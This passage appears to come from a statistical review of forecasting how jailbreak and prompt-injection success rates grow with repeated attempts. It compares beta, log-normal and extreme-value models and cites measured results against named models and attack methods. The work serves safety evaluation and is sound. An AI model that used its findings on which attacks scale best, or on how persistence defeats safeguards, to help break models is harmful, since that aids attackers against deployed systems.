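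These results are mainly evidence for the plain beta-binomial fit, because the criterion chose a single component 95% of the time. This is expected with small sets. A second component adds three parameters, and with 30 questions it must raise the log-likelihood by about 5 before the criterion selects it. Five attempts per question also give only six possible success counts, whose shares cannot determine the eight parameters of a three-component mixture. On the 3,600 questions, the criterion always chose one component with five attempts per question, but chose two or more in three quarters of the fits with 35 or more. It may therefore miss a second component in the difficulty distribution in the small experiments for which people need forecasts.

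Tironi and colleagues also compute 95% intervals for their forecasts. For 20 models on a 30-question contest, with five attempts at each question, the intervals for pass@60 were 25 percentage points wide on average, and all 20 contained the value from the full record. The intervals are somewhat wider than this comparison requires, because they allow for a different choice of questions, while the forecast and the full record use the same 30. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026) applies similar fits to coding tasks, partly to judge whether further sampling is likely to help.

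The plug-in method is a weak baseline because it treats every question without a success as impossible. Tironi and colleagues did not test the mixture against either the original line or the binned fit. Their forecasts reach at most 16 times beyond the data, from five attempts to 80. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts for k = 10,000 reach about 128 times beyond the data even with the largest budget, and further with smaller ones. A shorter extrapolation depends much less on whether the model has the right shape for problems with no observed successes.

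## Forecasting the success of repeated jailbreak attempts

The average success rate of a single jailbreak attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Suppose attacks on a list of harmful requests succeed 1% of the time on average. If the success rate is 1% for every request, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts at each will succeed at least once on practically all of them. But if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the attacker will succeed on only 1% of the requests, however many attempts they make. In general, if the average single-attempt success rate is q, ASR@k can be anywhere between q and 1 − (1 − q)^k.

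Repeating a harmful request can make a large difference even without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. They first generated one "greedy" answer to each request, with the model always picking the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

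| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the rise may come from errors by the judge, which labeled 10,000 answers per request and could have marked a harmless one as harmful. Still, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same success rate under greedy decoding, and their final rates differed by ten percentage points.

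### The anchored formula

Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a forecasting method called SABER (Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk). It takes n attempts at each request and estimates α with a beta-binomial fit. The version they prefer then ignores β and takes the level of the curve from the measured ASR@n. At large k the failure rate is a constant times k^(−α), and the constant cancels when one failure rate is divided by another:

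failure rate at k = failure rate at n × (n/k)^α

They call this estimator "anchored" because the forecast curve passes through the measured point. Errors in β no longer affect the forecast directly, and the measured point partly makes up for a poor fit of the beta distribution.

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3. The failure rate at 100 attempts is 0.4, and (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a forecast failure rate of about 0.2 at 1,000 attempts, or an ASR@1000 of about 80%.

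In the next table, ASR@100 stays at 60% and α varies. The last column gives the number of attempts per request needed to reach 95% ASR, which is n × (failure rate at n / 0.05)^(1/α).

| α | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@1,000,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 84.1% | 93.7% | 3.3 million |
| 0.3 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 102,000 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 18,000 |

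An error of 0.1 in α changes the forecast failure rate by a factor of (k/n)^0.1, which is 1.6 at 10,000 attempts and 2.5 at a million. The success rates in the table all approach 100%, so they hide how far apart the forecasts are. At a million attempts, the share of requests still unanswered ranges from 1% to 6%. The attacker's cost varies even more, by a factor of about 180. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but in their own formula it makes risk grow slowly.)

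Errors close to this size are realistic. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 requests with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Their formula then gives a standard error in α of just under 0.04 even with unlimited attempts at each request, so an estimate could easily be off by 0.07. Only more requests can reduce this part of the error. When they fixed the total at 10,000 simulated attempts, they got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

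### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench. They used 12 combinations of three attack methods (Text Augmentation, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1), two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. For each combination, they recorded 10,000 attempts per request and measured ASR@1000 from them. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times.

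The paper's abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, but its introduction gives 1.25. The errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right. The baseline's errors average 12.04 percentage points.

Six of the 12 combinations had a true ASR@1000 above 97%, which leaves little room to forecast too high. The other six are a harder test:

| Attack method | Target model | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
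|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
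| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

On these six, SABER's average error is 2.5 points and the baseline's is 17.3. The baseline is the weak plug-in method, so beating it is not much of an achievement. A better comparison is with the 2024 groups' original straight line, which Kazdan and colleagues did not test. Feng and colleagues include it as a variant of SABER and report that the anchored version did better in both settings, forecasting from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. They show the difference only in a chart.

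SABER's forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error for a developer, in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. The largest error was 6.05 percentage points, where the forecast left 17.5% of requests unanswered, about 1.5 times the true figure of 11.4%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work. The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, and one of the combinations where it failed also had a forecast that was too low.

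The method needs fairly little data. With 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a 95% success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, they forecast 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and even the main test goes only ten times beyond the data, so neither provides direct evidence about the million-attempt column in the table above.

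### When the weaker attack overtakes the stronger

On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM beats Text Augmentation when each gets one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, Text Augmentation is ahead. At 1,000 attempts, Text Augmentation succeeds on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted difficulty distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM has α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which gives an average single-attempt success rate of 27%. Because both parameters are well below 1, many requests succeed nearly every time and many almost never do. Text Augmentation has α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which gives an average rate of only 15%. But according to the fits, about 11% of requests have a success rate below 1 in 1,000 under Text Augmentation, compared with 26% under ADV-LLM. Requests that succeed easily raise ASR@1 but add nothing more after the first few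 attempts.

The ranking of target models can also change with the sampling budget. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small budgets, but to more requests at about 1,000 answers per request. An evaluation at a single budget can therefore rank both attacks and models wrongly for other budgets. For example, a developer who uses ASR@1 to decide which attack to defend against first would choose ADV-LLM, although Text Augmentation is the greater threat when an attacker can make a few dozen attempts.

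### One list, one request or a whole deployment

ASR@k is an average over a fixed list of requests, with k attempts at each. Readers can easily confuse it with an attacker's chance of success on a particular request, which depends on that request's p, or with the chance that at least one of a deployment's many queries produces harm. Those queries mostly differ from one another, and each may occur only once.

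The three can differ greatly even when the underlying rates are the same. Suppose success rates follow a beta distribution with α = 0.3 and an average of 1%, and each case involves 1,000 attempts.

| Quantity | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over the list, 1,000 attempts at each request | average of 1 − (1 − p)^1000 | 66% |
| Success on one chosen request with p = 0.0001 | 1 − (1 − p)^1000 | 9.5% |
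| Any success in 1,000 different requests drawn at random, one attempt at each | 1 − (1 − 0.01)^1000 | 99.996% |

The last row does not follow a power law. Each new request is a fresh draw from the whole distribution, so the chance of avoiding harm falls exponentially with the number of queries. An attacker who repeats one request keeps the same draw, and each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. Feng and colleagues derive both results in an appendix. They also show that mixing harmless queries in with repeated attempts at one request leaves the exponent unchanged, because only the number of attempts at that request matters.

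Even a tiny average rate of harmful answers matters at the scale of a deployment. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

If the average rate q were known, the chance of any harm in N queries would be 1 − (1 − q)^N. But q is hard to estimate, because a few very risky queries may account for most of it and a small test set may contain none of them. A deployment's risk depends on this right tail of the distribution, unlike success after many attempts on a fixed list, which depends on the left tail.

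Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast that end with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test query they find p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast three things for N new queries:

- worst-query risk, the largest p among them
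- behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold
- aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer

The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to rarer queries. The theory behind the line is that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is a straight line on these axes. If Q is the value of p that one query in N exceeds, the line means

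−log(Q) = A × N^(−c)

with A and c positive. The 2024 groups used the same formula for coverage, but here N counts different queries instead of repeated attempts.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has p above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.0001. The tenfold increase in N reduces −log(Q) by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, one query in 10,000 has p above about 0.002 and one in 100,000 has p above about 0.017. A test with 1,000 queries would probably contain no query with p that high.

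Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To avoid sampling billions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for tens or hundreds of thousands. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones.

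| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. These forecasts are much less accurate than SABER's, but the probabilities they predict are also much smaller. The worst-query forecast came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An underestimate gives a developer false confidence, and the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

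In a smaller test that was closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's p would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers who adapt would violate this assumption. The forecasts are also based on only ten data points, so a different test set could shift the line considerably. Jones and colleagues could check them over at most three powers of ten, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

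Relying on one specific sentence is another weakness, because a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's p. It matched direct-sampling estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a p of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift p by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

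*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model itself so that extreme-value forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate.

### How developers report attack success

Some developers now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 does so for prompt injection, using 1,804 recorded attacks on 37 scenarios from Gray Swan. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. These figures allow a comparison of the two models at 15 attempts. But at such low rates, success still grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the figures cannot show how fast the curve will flatten, which a forecast for 1,000 attempts would require.

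Success rates measured over a wider range of numbers of attempts are more informative. The Decoder reported success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. These figures imply a power-law exponent for the failure rate of 0.16 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and 0.25 over the second. Extrapolating with the second exponent gives a 79% success rate at 1,000 attempts, but the exponent was still changing.

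In another test reported by Anthropic, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had p = 0.0926, 200 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40. Against Opus 5, only 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but they broke 27 scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks more than three times as robust by the share of attempts that succeeded, but only slightly more robust by the number of scenarios broken. The Fable 5.1 result describes the product more than the model, because a safety filter redirected 95% of the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

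The measured effect of safeguards can also depend on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

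OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages per attempt, as described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks hidden in material the model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against the version called Sol. Given that average, if each target faced 100 independent attempts, the share of targets breached at least once could be anywhere from 3.77% to 98%.

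Developers could narrow this range without running more tests by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each request or scenario. The software released by Feng and colleagues can forecast ASR@k with a confidence interval from these counts alone. Readers could also use the unbiased estimator to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget, provided the attempts were independent and did not stop at the first success.

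## Evidence on whether the power law continues at larger budgets

The 2024 measurements stop at 10,000 attempts per problem. Beyond that, the failure rate could continue in at least four ways, each implying a different left tail. Two groups published relevant evidence from jailbreaks in 2026.

### Four possible continuations

The continuations are easiest to compare by their local exponent, which is the slope of the failure rate on logarithmic axes at a given k, with the minus sign dropped. When success rates are low, this exponent is close to k times the average p of the problems still unsolved. The table gives an example of each continuation, with local exponents calculated from the formulas.

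| Continuation | Left tail | Example | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponent | Power law | Beta, α = 0.35, β = 20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rising exponent | Log-normal | Median p = 0.01, σ = 2 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 2.16 |
| Exponential finish | No p below a positive minimum | The same beta, squeezed to start at p = 0.0001 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 100 |
| Ceiling | Some problems with p = 0 | The same beta, plus 5% impossible problems | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

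At 100 attempts the four exponents are fairly close. At 10,000, the rising exponent and the exponential finish are still hard to tell apart.

A rising exponent is evidence against a power law only if it keeps rising where a beta distribution would have levelled off. Under a beta distribution, the unsolved problems have an average p of α/(α + β + k), so the local exponent is roughly αk/(k + β) when β is much larger than α. It starts near zero, reaches half of α at k = β, and passes 90% of α at k = 10β.

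### Why log-normal difficulty gives a drifting exponent

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the difficulty of jailbreaks is log-normal, meaning that log p follows a bell curve. In this physical picture, a harmful answer has to cross a barrier of height E = −log p, which varies across requests with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

After k attempts, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with p below 1/k, or E above log k. The share of a bell curve that lies above log k is roughly

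exp(−(log k − μ)² / (2σ²))

The logarithm of the failure rate is therefore quadratic in log k. On logarithmic axes the curve is part of a parabola, and its slope steepens steadily:

local exponent ≈ (log k − μ)/σ²

Each tenfold increase in k eventually adds about 2.3/σ² to the exponent. If σ = 4, the increase is only 0.14, so the curve from a wide log-normal distribution can look straight over several powers of ten.

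The cut-off at p = 1/k is too sharp, and a better approximation finds the value of E that contributes most to the average. If W is the solution of W × e^W = σ² × k × e^(−μ), then

local exponent ≈ W/σ² + W/(2(1 + W)²)

The same integral appeared earlier in physics. *Asymptotics of superstatistics* averages exponentials over log-normal rates and also uses the Lambert W function to find the point that dominates the integral. This average is a Laplace transform, and *The Laplace transform of the lognormal distribution* (2018) notes that series expansions for it diverge, so researchers rely on approximations and numerical integration.

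Feng and colleagues assumed a beta distribution for SABER, whose density near zero follows a power of p. A log-normal density approaches zero faster than any power of p, so its exponent keeps rising as the budget grows.

### When one problem is left

On any finite set of solvable problems, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially with the number of attempts, because only the problem with the lowest success rate per attempt is then likely to remain unsolved.

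If the tail is a power law, we can estimate when the exponential finish starts. Suppose the share of problems with p below x is about x^b. Among P problems, the expected number below x is P × x^b, which equals 1 at x = P^(−1/b), so the smallest p in the set is of this order. The 2024 jailbreak study used 159 HarmBench requests. If b = 0.5, the smallest p among them is about 4 × 10^(−5), and the exponential finish would start at around 25,000 attempts. If b = 0.3, the smallest p is about 5 × 10^(−8), and the finish would start at around 20 million attempts.

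These figures are rough. They ignore the constant in front of x^b, which makes the smallest p about 27 times smaller when α = 0.35 and β = 20. Chance has an even larger effect, since across sets of 159 requests from the same source, the middle 90% of values for the smallest p would span a factor of about 3,400 at b = 0.5 and nearly 800,000 at b = 0.3.

The finish begins when about one problem remains unsolved, at a failure rate near 1/P. A simple count of solved problems cannot show it, because the number of unsolved problems can then only drop from one to zero. Curves drawn with the unbiased estimator can show it, because the estimated failure rate can fall far below 1/P.

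### Biroli's test at 10,000 attempts

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each attempt used a randomly perturbed version of a harmful request. The full model has five parameters because it also covers sampling several answers to the same perturbed version. With one answer per version, only the mean and spread of E matter.

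Biroli ran the 10,000-attempt test on only two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He fitted the parameters on 100 perturbed versions of each of 400 requests from AdvBench, then made 10,000 new attempts at each request and compared the failure rates with the forecasts. He used Granite Guardian, a small safety model, as the judge, and repeated the analysis with the HarmBench classifier and with a rule that both judges must agree.

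Beyond 100 attempts, the log-normal forecasts of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the model and judge. Forecasts from a beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94, and those from a fitted power law by 1.4 to 20. When Biroli fitted the log-normal model to half of the requests and forecast the other half, its forecasts were again more accurate than those from the beta distribution.

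The extrapolation is shorter than it sounds, though, because the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the test. Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 perturbed versions. Answers to the same version are not independent, but the data still contained a lot of information about requests with very low success rates, which makes the task much easier than forecasting 10,000 attempts from 100 answers.

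Biroli reports a local exponent that rises from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no plateau. These numbers match the 3B model with Granite as judge. In that case they are weak evidence for a log-normal, because a beta distribution with α = 2.5 and β = 50 has a similar average success rate, just under 5%, and its exponent also rises from about 0.1 at two attempts to 2 at 200.

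The set also had no requests hard enough to test the power law at large budgets. Each of the 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts, so the smallest p was about 0.009. From about 220 attempts, the local exponent therefore had to exceed 2, whatever the distribution of p. According to Biroli, the hardest request begins to dominate at 111 attempts, and the exponent later rises to about 100.

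Much of that minimum came from the judge's false positives. Biroli labelled 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. For the 20 hardest requests, two of 97 answers that only Granite had flagged were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a share ε of the answers to every request, no measured p can be below ε, and the curve must eventually decay exponentially. When the HarmBench classifier scores the same model, Biroli's fit puts the switch to exponential decay at about 20,000 attempts instead of 111.

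The evidence from the 7B model is clearer. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request accounted for more than half of its remaining failures, so the finite set of requests had little effect on the exponent. The last row of the table is calculated from αk/(k + β), with α = 0.68 and β = 126 chosen to match the HarmBench figures at both ends.

| Local exponent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | k = 30 | k = 100 | k = 300 | k = 1,000 | k = 3,000 |
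|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal fit, HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Beta distribution matched at both ends | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The beta distribution's exponent rises quickly and then flattens, while the measured exponents keep rising by similar amounts at each step. This lack of flattening is the best evidence against a constant exponent, at least up to 3,000 attempts. It does not prove that difficulty is log-normal, because a mixture of several beta distributions could match the same measurements over a limited range of attempts.

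The log-normal also fits less well with Granite as judge. With constants fitted to Granite's labels, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, well above the measured 0.89. One reason may be that four of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. They flatten the curve by keeping the measured failure rate from falling below 1%, which is about half the 2% or so that the formula predicts at 3,000 attempts.

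A second list of requests, 200 from HarmBench, gave a less decisive result. Biroli made 1,950 attempts at each request with the 3B model. With Granite as judge, the log-normal forecast was off by a factor of about 1.3, the beta by 1.5 and the power law by 6. With the stricter labels, every attempt failed on 86 or 135 of the requests, depending on which labels were used. The failure rate under these labels had barely begun to fall, so all three forecasts came within 10% of it and the comparison could not show which was better.

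If Biroli is right, the spread of difficulty matters as much to a developer as the typical difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it have similar fitted median values of p, about 6% and 5%. But Llama's spread is far wider (σ = 1.89 against 0.69), so the formula predicts that 1.5% of requests to Llama would still be unanswered after 1,000 attempts, and about 0.002% of requests to Gemma. Biroli fitted both models on only 40 perturbed versions of 100 requests, so these predictions remain untested.

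### Polynomial and exponential growth under different attacks

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had reported in March that the shape of the curve depends on the attack. They sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly, with and without adversarial text added to each harmful request, and used the model Mistral-7B as the judge. Without the added text, the failure rate followed a power law, which they call polynomial. With it, the failure rate fell much faster:

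- no added text: failure rate ≈ C × k^(−b)
- added text: failure rate ≈ C × k^(−b) × e^(−mk)

The local exponent in the second case is b + mk. The mk term is negligible while k is well below 1/m and dominates once k is well above b/m.

According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held for models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, for several attack methods, and on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Strong models could stay close to a power law under attack, as did the one that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from one.

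Their statistical explanation extends the power-law theorem to distributions of success rates that do not reach zero. Suppose the most resistant requests have a success rate of m, and the share of requests within a given distance of m grows as that distance to the power b. For small m, the failure rate at large k is then proportional to k^(−b) × e^(−mk). If m = 0, the exponential factor disappears, leaving the ordinary power law. On this account, a strong attack changes the shape of the curve by giving even the most resistant requests a success rate above zero.

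Halder and colleagues use a spin glass to explain why an attack would do this. Physicists developed this model for magnets whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. In Halder and colleagues' version, an answer is a string of binary digits, and the prompt sets random links between the digits. These links determine each string's energy, and strings with lower energy are more likely. The low-energy strings form many separate valleys, some of which count as unsafe.

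The added text acts like a magnetic field, tilting this landscape towards the unsafe valleys. When the tilt is weak, some prompts still lead almost entirely to safe valleys, so success rates extend down to zero and the curve is a power law. The curve becomes exponential under a strong tilt, because every prompt then has an appreciable chance of ending in an unsafe valley. Both regimes can be derived mathematically because the model is simple, but it is far removed from a real language model, and Halder and colleagues describe the match with their experiments as qualitative.

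Biroli suggests a simpler explanation for the exponential finish, which is that Halder and colleagues averaged over a finite list of requests. This could account for both of their regimes without assuming a minimum p for all possible requests. If the hardest request has p = 10^(−6) without the added text, the finish starts far beyond 10,000 attempts, and the measured curve can look like a power law. If the text raises p to 0.001, the finish starts at about 1,000 attempts. In a stronger model, p would stay low and the curve would stay straighter.

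Biroli did not test this on the same attacks, and says the barrier model does not cover attacks that optimise their text step by step. But the argument about finite lists holds for any attack, as long as the repeated answers to each request are independent.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to keep the attack fixed and add requests. If all requests share a true minimum per-attempt success rate m, the number of attempts needed to finish stays near 1/m however many requests are added. If the tail is a power law, ten times as many requests multiply that number by about 10^(1/b), which is 100 for b = 0.5 and over 2,000 for b = 0.3.

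Log-normal difficulty is harder to distinguish from a true minimum. Increasing the number of requests from 400 to 4,000 would delay the finish by a factor of only about 3.3 with the spread fitted to the Qwen 7B model and 1.4 with the spread fitted to the 3B model, both judged by Granite. Distinguishing such a small shift from chance would take many thousands of requests.

Biroli ran a version of this test by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential finish moved to larger k as the subsets grew, as the finite-set explanation predicts. But a true minimum could produce the same pattern if few requests lie close to it, because small subsets would usually miss them. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires requests beyond the original 400.

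The number of requests still unanswered when the curve turns exponential also helps explain why it turns. If the requests' success rates are drawn from a distribution whose tail reaches zero, the curve for a finite set turns exponential only when about one request is left. If the curve for 400 requests turned exponential with 80 still unanswered, many requests would have to share nearly the same low success rate. The success counts for individual requests would show whether they do.

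Researchers would also need to check by hand a sample of the successes from requests with and without the added text. The judge's false alarms could explain the difference between Halder and colleagues' two conditions only if they occurred more often on answers to the altered requests.

No comparable test exists for mathematics or programming, although part of one would take little work. Brown and colleagues have released enough samples on MATH and CodeContests to compute local exponents and look for a plateau. Each set has fewer than 150 problems, so the estimates would become noisy once only a handful remained unsolved.

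### Impossible problems and very hard ones

If p is exactly zero for some problems, coverage cannot reach 100%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that, with independent attempts, the limit of expected coverage is one minus the share of such problems. It also gives an example in which the early part of a curve is of little use for predicting this limit.

Two sets of problems can have the same coverage at one and two attempts but differ at larger budgets. In one set, success rates follow a beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 8.1. In the other, 10 problems in 19 have a success rate of 0.19 and the rest have a success rate of 0. Both sets have an average pass@1 of 10% and an average pass@2 of 18.1%. At ten attempts, coverage is 52% in the first set and 46% in the second. At 100 attempts, it is 90% and 53%. As the number of attempts grows further, coverage approaches 100% in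 the first set and remains at about 53% in the second.

More attempts would easily distinguish those two sets, but no number of attempts can distinguish p = 0 from every small positive p. Suppose a share z of the problems is impossible. Giving those problems a success rate of ε instead would change the distribution of results from n attempts at a randomly chosen problem by at most z × n × ε, which is negligible for any given n if ε is small enough. Pythia 12B leaves 16 or so MATH problems unsolved, and its coverage will stop at 87.5% if they all have p = 0 but eventually reach 100% if they all have a tiny positive p. A run of n failures gives only an upper limit on p, which at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 0.0003 for 10,000 attempts.

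Testing more problems does not remove this difficulty. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t attempts at each of many problems are enough to recover the distribution of success probabilities to within an error of order 1/t. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood is optimal when problems far outnumber the attempts at each. The 2017 result measures error by the average distance the success probabilities would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an eighth of the problems from p = 0 to p = 10^(−6) therefore counts as an error of only about 10^(−7), far below what 10,000 attempts per problem can detect. An estimated distribution can be almost exactly right by this measure and still give the wrong ceiling.

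A statistical model can include a ceiling by allowing a share of problems to have p = 0. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* found this particularly informative in one of its coding experiments, where many success rates were close to zero. The estimated share depends on the distribution of p assumed for the other problems, because a distribution with more problems just above zero can account for the same failures without any impossible problems.

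Under Biroli's strictest labels, which required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 requests to the 7B model and 39 of those to the 3B model never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. The log-normal formula, which gives every request some chance of success, predicts about 46 and 45 such failures. These failures are therefore not evidence of a ceiling, but they don't rule one out.

Sampling settings can determine whether more attempts could ever solve some problems. With ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so a problem's chance of being solved on one attempt, p, is above zero if a correct answer fits within the length limit. A setting that discards unlikely tokens can make p exactly zero, and so can a wrong answer key if no answer would satisfy it. Even when p is positive, it may be too small for the problem to be solved at any realistic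 budget, as with p = 10^(−30).

Sampling therefore cannot show that coverage approaches 100%. The original power-law formula and the beta distribution both have a limit of 100% built in, so a good fit to either is not evidence for that limit. In Biroli's data for the 7B model under the strictest labels, 10,000 attempts per request produced at least one harmful answer to 89% of the requests. The other 11% probably have success rates below about 0.0003 per attempt.

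## Experiments and models that drop independence or the perfect checker

The theory assumes independent attempts and a checker that is always right. In practice, people often retry within one conversation, paste error messages back to the model, or rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Depending on the departure, the success rate can rise faster than the theory predicts or stop rising, or wrong answers can be counted as successes.

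### Correlation that comes only from unequal difficulty

Attempts can be correlated across a set of problems even when they are independent on each one. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. An attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the problem is probably an easy one, so the chance that a second attempt succeeds rises to 82%. Pass@2 is therefore 59%, while two independent attempts with p = 0.5 would give 75%. Averaging over the difficulty distribution already accounts for this correlation, so it needs no further correction.

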